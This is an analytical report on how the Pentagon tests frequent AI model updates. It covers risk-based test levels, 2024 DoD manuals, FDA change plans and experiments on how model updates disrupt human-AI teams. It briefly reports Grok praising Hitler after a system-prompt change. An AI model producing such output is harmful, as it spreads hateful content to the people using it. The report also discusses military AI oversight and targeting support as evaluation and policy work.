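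Google's advantage seems to come from running its government service on its ordinary commercial infrastructure, with software keeping sensitive work separate. New models can therefore reach government users sooner. As at Dhahran, getting software to its users can take longer than writing it. Same-day deployment leaves no time for a team trial after public release, so any trial would need early access to the model. But the portal's users mostly draft, summarise and look things up, so its record is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon updates systems that help choose targets.

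### Whether deployment has outrun evaluation

The fullest criticism of these policies is by Kane and Chaudhry, published in August 2026 in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site. They support faster adoption and call the removal of old barriers long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon can't evaluate what it now deploys. It is short of engineers, computing power, usable data and independent ways to test models, and security authorisation for a single system can take 12 to 18 months. The cuts at DOT&E have made this worse, and the department relies on benchmarks from its suppliers. On 1 May it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff.

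Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping evaluation defeats the purpose of speed. If nobody has established how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. They also worry that operators will defer too readily to a fluent model that supplies exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets. As evidence of unreliability, they cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those rates are a poor guide to a tool that works from supplied intelligence, but the spread suggests that users can't carry over expectations from one model or task to another.

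Part of their case is overstated. They attribute the one-month deadline to the June memorandum, but its published text contains no such figure. The figure comes from the January strategy, which calls for arrangements that make deployment possible within a month. Their point about responsibility is better supported. Assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars, but the memorandum names no single Pentagon office to carry it out.

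The official reply has addressed calls to slow AI development, which Kane and Chaudhry hadn't made. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rejected such calls as "unilateral disarmament" while accepting that the technology carries risks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A better reply would be that the shortages they describe will take years to fix, and that crews would have to use old models until then. Advocates could add that people abandon tools that lag behind. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build software agents, more than the model's age.

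Small edits can also do damage, so quick checks are harder to rely on. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, cites Grok's praise of Hitler after xAI updated its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. She argues that military systems have always needed independent assessment of suppliers' claims. Advocates of speed could answer that such a fault is obvious to users and quick to reverse. Users would find it much harder to notice that a model ranks targets slightly worse than its predecessor.

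Maven has since had its model replaced. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The Pentagon has been moving to other suppliers because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. In September, Michael reported that all work on Maven had switched months earlier, so the combination of staff and model that worked on that operation no longer exists.

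According to Vincent, Michael's evidence that the change went well is that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending a decision that Anthropic was fighting in court. Neither users' preferences nor the number of people using GenAI.mil, which Stanley put at up to two million a week, is a joint score. The January strategy promised better evidence, with users taking part in initial demonstrations of its priority projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed that July deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

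## The case for scaling tests to the risk of each change

The middle view is that a programme and its testers should agree in advance which kinds of change need only automated checks, which need a short session with users and which need a full team trial. They should also set *retest triggers*, the conditions that make a new trial compulsory. Requiring a new trial for every material change, or shipping every update immediately, would treat an adjusted threshold the same as a model from a new supplier.

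Scaling tests to risk can greatly reduce trial time. If the vehicle aid has monthly releases and each one gets a 90-day trial, the programme runs 1,080 days of trials a year (12 × 90). If eight of the twelve releases need only automated checks, three need a 14-day session with analysts and one needs the full 90 days, the total falls to 132 days. The reduction is only worth having if each change gets the right level of testing, so it matters who sorts the changes and by what criteria.

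### Four levels of test in 2003

The Pentagon began sorting software changes in this way more than 20 years ago. The Department of Defense's *Guidelines for Conducting Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) for Software-Intensive System Increments*, in force from June 2003, applied to systems that arrived in instalments, or increments. The *core increment*, which provided the basic infrastructure, had a full operational test, and its results became the baseline for later ones. After that, the amount of testing depended on risk, and the aim was "affordable confidence". The procedure had four steps:

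1. The service's operational test agency, which runs its operational tests and reports on them independently, collected information from the programme office, the developmental testers and the users.
2. The agency rated the chance that the increment would fail as insignificant, low, moderate or high. Data for a true probability seldom exist, so it judged six areas instead: development, implementation, technology, complexity, safety and security. One suggested method was to rate the whole increment at least as high as its worst area.
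3. It rated the effect of a failure on the mission as minor, moderate, major or catastrophic.
4. It looked up both ratings in a matrix to find one of four levels of test, and took the proposal to DOT&E for approval.

The effect on the mission counted for more than the chance of failure. An increment with a low chance of failure but a catastrophic effect needed Level IV testing, the highest level, while one with a high chance of failure but a minor effect needed only Level III. If the risk was moderate or lower, DOT&E could leave both the testing and the fielding decision to the service.

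The timetable suited slow releases. The agency had to brief DOT&E at least 120 days before a test began and had up to 90 days afterwards to finish its report. A programme with monthly releases would put out four new versions between the briefing and the first day of testing.

### Three levels in 2010

The next version came from J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E. *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (Gilmore, 2010) in effect merged the two lightest levels into one and kept the other two much as they were, though the two schemes match only approximately.

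| Level in 2003 | Level in 2010 | What happens | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | I | Developers test the change. In the 2003 scheme a few sites then use it, and the test agency reviews their feedback before full release. | Maintenance upgrades and small patches |
| II | I | The test agency watches developmental tests and suggests realistic cases to add. | Minor improvements |
| III | II | Typical users do real or scripted tasks in a realistic setting, and the test agency collects its own data. | Modest, self-contained new capabilities |
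| IV | III | The test agency runs a full operational test. | New or significant capabilities |

For the vehicle aid, the step from Level I to Level II in the 2010 scheme matters most because Level II is the first level that requires a dedicated test with analysts. A Level II test can serve as a small team trial if the testers score the joint result.

Gilmore let each test agency use its own rating scales but offered three-point scales as an example. The matrix gives the level of test for each pair of ratings.

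| Likelihood of the problem | Minimal impact on the mission | Moderate impact | Severe or catastrophic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | II | III | III |
| Possible | I | II | III |
| Negligible | I | I | II |

The agency rates every risk to a capability, and the highest rating decides the level. When in doubt, it rates the likelihood high. Any irreversible change or risk with a severe impact, however unlikely, needs at least Level II.

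The impact rating measures the effect on the mission, so the complete loss of a function can still have a low impact if another system does the same job. A programme manager could argue that losing the vehicle aid would have a low impact because analysts can search images by hand. That is true only while enough analysts still have the time and skill to do so.

Gilmore also wanted assessors to consider people, noting that human and organisational factors are often cited as the root cause of shortfalls in IT projects. His list of questions covers operators' skills, training and the interface, along with how much hardware and software has changed since the last full operational test. That last question also appears in the 2003 guidelines and guards against a long run of small updates. But none of the questions covers which errors users have learned to expect, so an agency could answer them all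 about a retrained model and still overlook the change most likely to upset the analyst's habits.

Both schemes left out weapons. The 2003 guidelines excluded software embedded in them "pending further study", and the 2010 version also excluded strategic and tactical command and control. In a footnote, Gilmore wrote that a risk-based approach could in principle suit any programme, but was unlikely to help where risks to life were common. The method was therefore developed on systems such as business software, where mistakes rarely kill anyone. The vehicle aid might have qualified as an information system, but software that directs fire would not have.

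Supporters of scaled testing can answer that a lethal system belongs in the right-hand column of the matrix, where almost every change needs a full test. For such a system, scaled testing would be nearly the same as requiring a trial for every material change. The two approaches differ much more for advisory aids.

### What the matrix leaves out

Neither matrix takes account of the harm done by waiting. Gilmore limited the impact rating to performance and excluded effects on cost and schedule. By the previous section's cost comparison, a trial before fielding is worth the delay only when

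*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*g* × *D*) / (*h* × *t*)

where *p* is the chance of a bad update, *g* and *h* are the daily stakes of a good and a bad one, *D* is the length of the trial and *t* is the time before someone notices a bad one.

The table keeps two of the earlier assumptions about the vehicle aid: the team misses 30 more vehicles a day with a bad update, and the programme takes 14 days to notice.

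| Update | Length of trial | Test first if the chance of a bad update is above |
|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining that finds one more vehicle a day | 14 days | 3% |
| Urgent retraining that finds ten more a day | 14 days | 25% |
| The same urgent retraining | 90 days | 68% |

If one update in ten is bad, the routine update should wait for a 14-day trial and the urgent one shouldn't. The matrix would put both at the same level, because they are equally likely to fail and failure would have the same impact. A programme could fix this with a separate rule for emergencies that lets it field the update and start the required test on the same day.

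The older guidelines account for part of *t*. The 2003 guidelines allowed the lightest level of testing only for changes that a programme could remove quickly and easily, and the 2010 guidelines required users to take part in testing irreversible changes. But being able to restore the old version helps only once someone has noticed that the new one is worse.

### What changed in 2024

On 9 December 2024 the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) cancelled Gilmore's guidelines. The manual drops their restriction to information systems and covers all software in defence systems, including software embedded in weapons. It requires every programme's test strategy to draw on a *risk-based level of test assessment*, but contains no levels, scales or matrix.

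More detail is in a companion manual on test strategies, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024). There, the assessment determines how much independent testing a programme needs for each decision and how much data it can reuse from earlier tests. The manual lists nine factors as examples:

- the complexity of the system
- the degree of user engagement
- the quality of the requirements
- the quality of the plans for fielding
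- how closely the test environment reflects operations
- the adequacy of the contractor's and developmental testing
- the quality and extent of the contractor's support
- insight into the development process and the product's quality
- sensitivity to failure or compromise

The last factor resembles the old impact rating, and most of the others concern the likelihood of failure. None of them measures how much has changed since the last full test, although assessors may add other factors. Two teams could apply all nine to the same update and reach different answers, and without a matrix, no one could tell which team had departed from the rules.

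Under the older guidelines, the operational test agency did the rating, but the Department of Defense now gives that job to a working group that the programme manager charters. The group includes the test agency, users, intelligence staff, AI specialists and behavioural analysts, with a DOT&E representative if the programme is on that office's oversight list. DOT&E approves the resulting strategy for programmes on the list, and the official who decides whether a programme may proceed approves it for the rest.

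The strategy is due at least 30 days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree otherwise. A programme with weekly releases can't write a new strategy for each one, so it has to decide in advance how it will treat each kind of change.

The software manual still requires considerable testing with people. The strategy must include tests of each release with suitable mission scenarios in a realistic environment, and describe how testers will evaluate workload, training and users' trust at the pace of development. Testers repeat regression tests in three phases, and users try the software before it enters service. The test agency must run an independent operational test if the data already gathered are insufficient. It decides the type and size of the test, which allows it to disagree with an optimistic working group.

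The software manual defines regression testing as a search for defects in "unchanged areas" of the software, a definition that fits retrained models poorly. In ordinary code, an engineer can identify the parts that nobody changed. But retraining can shift any of a model's weights, so even if the new images showed only radars, testers can't assume that the model handles trucks as it did before.

### The AI manual and its triggers

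A separate manual for AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on the same day. It comes closest to an official version of the middle view, because programme managers must set the criteria that will trigger operational testing after a system is in the field. Its other requirements fill in what has to happen between one trial and the next:

- The strategy must include a plan for evaluating how people and the system work together.
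- A monitoring plan must identify changes in the design or the environment that may call for more operational testing.
- Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and which regression tests and other checks follow.
- Testers must support monitoring in the field, including the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly.

To assess the team, testers following the AI manual evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. An analyst who knows the old vehicle aid well may pass both tests and then fail them after an update. Under the manual, the amount of testing also depends on the model's role and place in the workflow, which suits a definition of risk based on the operator's job.

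Its requirement that testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see would also help. This set should grow over time. Without it, a developer could tune each new version to the test images, and every update would appear low risk.

What the manual lacks is a number. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the parent instruction on operational testing, calls for "clear and quantifiable" criteria but also sets no values. Its two examples of a trigger are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, such as a new mission. Neither example is a model update. For the vehicle aid, criteria that meet the description might include these hypothetical ones:

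- A year has passed since the last team trial.
- On the same stored images, the number of flags differs by more than 10% from the version used in that trial.
- The aid goes to a region or a season that the trial did not cover.
- Any report can go onward without an analyst where previously it could not.

Anyone can check whether the aid has met these conditions. Justifying a limit of 10% rather than 5% or 20% is much harder and requires data on how the team's results change as the model changes. A programme without such data will be tempted to decide how many trials it can run and then choose a limit that requires only that many.

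The Department of Defense also excluded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" from the manual until test procedures for them mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, so it covers a retrained vehicle detector but not the commercial language models on GenAI.mil and in Maven. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for frontier models therefore applies to systems for which its main manual on testing AI in operations has no procedure. The parent instruction and the software manual do not exclude these types of AI, so a programme that fields a language model must still test it.

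### Whether the manuals still apply

The 2024 texts were slow to displace older ones. In February 2025 the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) said that the new parent instruction had replaced all previous Pentagon policy on operational testing. But DAU's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, bases the level of test on the cancelled 2010 guidelines. A programme that follows it would at least have a matrix. The parent instruction refers testers of AI systems to "DoDM 5000.97", although the AI manual is numbered 5000.101.

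The Pentagon can amend or cancel a manual without Congress, and its Barrier Removal Board could waive a retest trigger because no statute requires one. Anyone relying on the 2024 manuals should therefore check the department's directives website for a later version and ask whether the programme has a waiver.

### Approved change plans in medicine

Medical regulators have a more formal version of the same idea. A manufacturer that expects to keep retraining an AI device can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change plan*, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts:

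1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from another type of scanner.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both one at a time and together.

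A manufacturer that follows the plan can release the new version without another application to the FDA, but only if the version meets the agreed results. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. By analogy, a plan for the vehicle aid could cover retraining on snow scenes, but not sending reports onward without an analyst.

Under the guidance, manufacturers plan how to tell users about an update and any difference in performance. This information helps a radiologist who has learned the old version's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well the radiologist works with the new version. Whether clinicians take part in the tests depends on the change and the protocol, so a plan could keep the model's accuracy within agreed limits without testing how well clinicians work with the model.

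A military version would still improve on the 2024 manuals in one respect, because an outside body would have to agree to the plan and the pass marks in advance. The FDA does this before the manufacturer has an update it is impatient to sell. Under the manuals, a Pentagon programme that is not on the oversight list can get its strategy approved within its own chain of command.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the initial conformity assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European armed forces do not have to apply this rule to an aid like the one in the example.

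### Seven updates to the vehicle aid

The table below rates the seven kinds of change from the first section on Gilmore's three-point scales. The ratings are this report's own application of the published criteria, and no test agency has endorsed them. They use the cancelled 2010 matrix because the 2024 manuals contain no replacement. The impact is moderate in every row but the last, on the assumption that a poor update degrades the analysts' work without stopping it.

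| Change | What changes for the analyst | Likelihood and impact | Test that follows | Gap in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt code, same weights | Nothing, if flags and speed stay the same | Negligible, moderate | Level I: automated checks | How closely the outputs must match if the rebuild compresses the model |
| New decision threshold | 1,600 flags a shift instead of 1,000, with time for the same 200 checks | Likely, moderate | Level III: full test | Whether a setting that units can alter themselves counts as an update |
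| Retraining | Some familiar errors disappear and new ones appear | Possible, moderate | Level II: session with analysts | How far the errors can move before a trial is compulsory |
| New object class | Flags for mobile radars, with which the analyst has no experience | Possible, moderate | Level II: session with analysts | Whether the test must cover trucks again |
| New interface | The same flags in a new order, and a button that accepts ten at once | Possible, moderate | Level II: session with analysts | Whether a change outside the model can meet an AI retest trigger |
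| Replaced model | Knowledge of the old model's errors may be useless | Likely, moderate | Level III: full test | Which AI procedure applies if the new model is generative |
| Wider role | High-scoring flags go onward without a decision by the analyst | Possible, severe | Level III: full test | How many reports can bypass the analyst before this is a new mission |

Six of the seven changes need analysts in the test, so scaling by risk saves less than you would expect from the figures at the start of this section, unless most releases are patches. If the programme retrains the model every month and gives each version a 14-day session, it still needs 168 days a year. That is far fewer than 1,080 days, but somebody has to release analysts from their duties every month.

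Under the matrix, a new threshold requires a full test because the added workload is almost certain and the analysts have no time to absorb it. This may look excessive, and a test agency could design a short trial around that single issue. But Gilmore's Level III is a full operational test, so an agency that wanted a smaller one would have to explain why the ratings were too high.

An engineer who sees the new threshold as one edited number in a settings file might rate the likelihood of trouble as negligible. That one judgement would drop the change from Level III to Level I. The engineer would have used the matrix correctly, but would have rated the likelihood of trouble in the software instead of in the analyst's shift.

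Similarly, adding a button that accepts ten flags at once would not change the model's score on any test, but it encourages analysts to stop checking the flags. If a programme bases its retest triggers only on the model's outputs, this interface update will never prompt a retest.

Widening the aid's role adds the most risk. If the aid became part of a weapon system, the separate directive on autonomy in weapons would also apply. Otherwise, the size of the test depends largely on whether the programme and its testers call the change a new mission.

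### Programmes that rate their own changes

Critics of scaled testing point out that a programme under pressure to deliver has an incentive to rate its own changes as low risk. A manager can ship an update that week if it is rated low risk, but has to find analysts and wait for them if it is rated moderate. This can skew ratings without anyone lying, because most updates fall near a boundary, and a manager who resolves each doubtful case in favour of speed will end up with hardly any trials.

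The objection is stronger under the 2024 manuals than under the 2010 guidelines. Under the older schemes, an independent agency rated the risk and had to assume the worst when in doubt. Now a group chartered by the programme manager rates it, with no fixed scale. DOT&E's approval is a check on programmes under its oversight, but the Pentagon has cut that office's staff.

Douglas Schmidt, who approved the 2024 manuals as DOT&E's director, has criticized those cuts. A small office could in principle handle tests scaled to risk better than a trial for every update, because it could concentrate on the risky updates. But it needs enough people to read the low-risk ratings and challenge some of them.

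The best reply to the critics is to leave the programme as little as possible to rate once an update exists. If the trigger is a 10% change in the number of flags, a computer can compare the old and new versions on images that the testers hold, and the manager's opinion of the update doesn't matter. People would then argue about the 10% limit instead, but they would do so earlier, when no particular release is waiting. A manager can still press for a generous limit then, so the test agency has to be able to refuse.

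Supporters can add that the rival rules have the same problem. Managers have a reason to call changes immaterial if every *material* change needs a trial. Shipping every update immediately and correcting it in use relies on the same managers to admit that a fielded update has made the team worse.

Random checks would help where risk ratings still depend on judgement. Testers could run team trials on one in four of the updates rated low risk, chosen at random. If a programme underrated four updates in a year, testers would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of picking at least one of them. The trials would also show how often low-rated updates make teams worse, which programmes need to know to set their triggers. But a programme would need spare analysts and testers, and would have to reserve them before it knew which releases the testers would choose.

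## Does a more accurate model make a better team?

Experiments since 2019 have found that a better model can make a team worse, or help it less than would be expected from its scores. This matters because programmes usually cite a new model's higher scores when they want to release an update. If higher scores always produced better teams, most updates could go out without a trial involving analysts. Most participants in the experiments were paid novices doing simple tasks, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to trained crews.

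### What an update does to learned habits

Operators can use their knowledge of a model's error boundary only if its errors coincide with something they can see, such as darkness or long shadows.

Suppose the vehicle aid now has to classify 1,000 images by whether they contain a vehicle. The old model gets 100 of them wrong, all among the 200 taken at night. The analyst has learned this, so she accepts the model's answers on the 800 daylight images and judges the night images herself. She is right 90% of the time, so she gets 20 of the night images wrong. The team is right on 98% of all the images.

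A retrained model errs on only 50 images, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95%. Ten are night images that the old model also got wrong, and the other 40 are daylight images that the old model got right. If the analyst keeps her habits, she still makes 20 mistakes on night images and now also accepts the model's 40 wrong answers on daylight images, so the team's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%.

| Model | What the analyst checks by hand | Errors that remain | Team accuracy |
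|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 night images | 20 of her own | 98% |
| New | 200 night images, as before | 20 of her own, 40 of the model's | 94% |
| New | Nothing | 50 of the model's | 95% |
| New | 200 daylight images that include all 40 daylight errors | 20 of her own, 10 of the model's | 97% |
| New | 50 daylight images that include all 40 daylight errors | 5 of her own, 10 of the model's | 98.5% |

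The analyst's checks of night images helped with the old model, which was right on only half of them. The new model is right on 95% and the analyst on 90%, so her checks now add errors. A newcomer who accepted all of the new model's answers on these images would be right more often than she is.

The last two rows assume that the analyst has fully learned the new error boundary. The team's score then depends on how narrowly she can identify the risky images. If she knows only that the errors lie somewhere among 200 similar daylight images, the team reaches 97%, still below its score with the old model. An update can therefore leave a team permanently worse off even though the new model makes fewer errors, because those errors are harder to isolate.

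### The experiment behind the idea

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a better model can make a worse team because of users' past experience. A shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the game they used to test this. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

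In each round, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and workers had to learn the error boundary to make money.

The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

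- **Same boundary:** Marvin made fewer errors, but on the same kind of object.
- **Compatible boundary:** Marvin's errors shrank to part of the old group, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares.
- **Incompatible boundary:** Marvin began to err on objects it used to get right.

Compatible updates raised the team's score. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores fell at the update, then levelled off again as workers learned the new boundary. Workers who kept avoiding all blue squares after the compatible update lost nothing, but keeping old habits after the incompatible update led to 16-cent mistakes.

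The payoffs helped produce this result. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the better model was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong answer was enough to cancel that gain. Bansal and colleagues chose the penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and such a penalty suits software that helps select targets. For a tool whose mistakes do little harm, the same update might have left teams better off from the first round.

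### Scoring an update for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues borrowed the term *backward compatible* from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. They call an update *locally compatible* with a user's picture of the model if the new model is right on every input where the user trusts the model and the old version was right. Since developers rarely know what each user trusts, they also define a *compatibility score* that leaves the user out:

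*C* = (inputs that both models get right) / (inputs that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update adds no new errors. The researchers trained pairs of models on three prediction tasks, using 200 examples for the first version and 5,000 for the second, and averaged the results over 500 runs. In the table, "ranking" is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

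| Task | Simple statistical model: ranking, old to new | Compatibility | Small neural network: ranking, old to new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an offender will reoffend | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will default | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

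Every update improved the model's ranking, but each new version got wrong at least 24% of the answers the old one had got right. The size of the improvement was a poor guide to compatibility. In the hospital task, the neural network improved more than the statistical model but kept far more of its old right answers.

These scores probably overstate the problem for a mature military system. A programme that retrains every month doesn't multiply its training data by 25 each time. A score of 0.40 also requires at least one of the two models to be wrong on 37.5% of cases or more, because a new model that gets wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor got right can make up for those errors only on cases the predecessor got wrong.

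When both models are accurate, an update can do damage even with a much higher score that sounds reassuring. In the night-image example, the new model is still right on 860 of the 900 images the old model got right, a score of 0.96. The lowest possible score at those accuracies is 0.94, so nearly every error the new model makes is on an image the old model got right.

Like a limit on the number of changed flags, the compatibility score does not account for where the new errors are. If the 40 new errors had been in the night images, the score would still be 0.96, but the team would have stayed at 98% because the analyst would have checked those images anyway.

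### Training a model to keep its right answers

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing how they train it. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call *dissonance*:

total loss = *L* + λ × *D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, *D* is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those examples get. With λ at 2, an error on one of them counts three times as much as an equally bad error elsewhere. In the researchers' tests, developers could at first gain compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but a highly compatible model could be noticeably less accurate.

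The penalty weights all new errors equally, although a new error on an image the analyst always checks does little harm. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) gave extra weight to the kinds of case a particular user had met before. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user. But in one dataset of students' answers, the method chosen for each person did slightly worse than the general penalty for three of the ten people.

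Martinez and colleagues tested their method on stored data, so nobody worked with the resulting models. The method also needs a user's future cases to resemble past ones, which they won't if an enemy repaints its trucks. For the vehicle aid, a separate model for each analyst would multiply the versions to test. A programme could instead apply one penalty to the daylight images that nearly all its analysts accept.

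### Whether people notice a new model

An analyst who notices that the daylight answers have got worse can start checking them. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice when the model changes, using two face-recognition models that Microsoft released in 2017 and 2021. In the study, 252 online participants each did eight searches to identify people in American Civil War photographs. The software picked one of the two models at random for each search, and participants then judged whether it was the one they had used in the previous search.

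At the same settings, the old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new one returned 20. The new model found 76% of the true matches, compared with 54% for the old. Despite these differences, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed only 48.87% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Participants recognised 57% of real changes, but they also reported a change in 62% of the cases where there was none. Their answers were related to how accurate each model had seemed to them. The number of results made no significant difference, although the screen displayed it for both searches. Participants rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they had (34 against 18 for the old model, on a scale from −100 to 100), so they noticed better results without recognising that the system was different.

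Their own performance improved less than the model's:

| Measure of participants' choices | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true matches in the results that they found | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Share of their chosen matches that were right | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| False-positive rate when the results contained no true match | 25.40% | 27.50% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal. That may understate the new model's benefit, because the first row counts only the matches that a model had already shown the participant. If a model finds 54% of the true matches and people spot 56% of those, together they find about 30%. For the new model, the same calculation gives about 48% (0.76 × 0.63). The two rates come from separate measurements, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the better model helped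 the team considerably.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can miss a change of model, but it only weakly supports the claim that a better model doesn't help. We can learn little from it about disrupted habits, because participants had only eight searches to form habits and the model could change at each one. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance or correct for the number of tests they ran.

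A second study by Mohanty and colleagues followed ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for this kind of work. They already knew the old model and could switch between it and the new one. Over two weeks, they investigated 100 photographs and preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

These users didn't form a shared or accurate picture of the models from experience. Some believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one suspected the new model was reading words on the photographs. Their diaries recorded which model they found useful but not whether they identified more people correctly, so the study can't show how the update affected their work.

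### How slowly beliefs change

Even people who get clear feedback tend to adjust too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was more accurate on some tasks than others. It gave ten answers per task, and after each one participants learned whether it was right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

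The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the rational response to new evidence. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 90% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten earlier answers. If the AI then gets only five of the next ten right, the estimate should fall to 70% ((9 + 5) / 20). Participants changed their estimates about half as much as the rule required, which in this example would leave them at 80%. They also carried some of their belief from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher.

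No one replaced the AI during the experiment, so the results apply only indirectly to updates. But an analyst is in a similar position when her model is replaced and the screen looks the same, and she may have far more past experience to revise than the participants did. If she expects 99% accuracy after seeing 1,000 images and the new model gets 95 of the next 100 right, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate only to 98.6%. That estimate is reasonable if she thinks she is still using the old model. A notice that the model has changed would give her a reason to discount what she had learned.

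The average also hides large differences between people. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. When people did change an estimate, they changed it by almost as much as Bayes' rule required. Those who never changed an estimate were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task, while the others cut their average error from about 31 points to 21.

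Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have changed their minds without moving the slider. If analysts differ in the same way, a team's average score after an update could look acceptable because most analysts had adapted, while a few still accepted the new errors. Testers should also look at individual scores.

Overreacting to an AI's mistakes can also do harm. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers were right. One group saw ten normal answers, then five confident but wrong ones, then 45 normal ones. After the wrong answers, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a group that saw only normal answers, and earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2.

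One experiment varied the number of bad answers people saw. By the last 20 questions, those who had seen five were again judging the AI almost as well as the unaffected group (90% right against 92%), but they were still betting less (5.3 cents against 6.8). This suggests that operators may keep underusing a model after its fault is gone. The earlier cost comparison left out that effect because it covered harm only until the day the old version returned.

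### Notices, demonstrations and retraining

The easiest remedy is to tell operators about the update. A notice could prompt an analyst to question her old habits, but she wouldn't learn from "the model is now 95% accurate" that the night images have become safe and some daylight ones risky, and she might reasonably respond by checking less.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared text notices of a software agent's updates with demonstrations of them. They analysed results from 280 participants, who corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system produced an updated agent. One group received only a text notice. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. These demonstrations used the board where the participant had just corrected the agent,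 a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

The choice of demonstration mattered most when an update had made the agent worse overall. In those cases, participants who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so asking operators whether a briefing helped them is a poor way to test whether it did.

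The group that received only a notice ended up with the weakest agents, but the comparison isn't fair because its members had to take every update, including the bad ones, while the others could refuse. The experiment also measured whether people could pick the better agent. That is a different skill from working well with a new agent, and military analysts will often have no choice of version.

For the vehicle aid, a similar demonstration would show analysts the 40 daylight images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Developers can find these "negative flips" by running both versions on labelled test data. Analysts could then practise on a mixed set of images until they learned which ones to check. This works only for errors that appear in the tests, and only if analysts can see what the images have in common.

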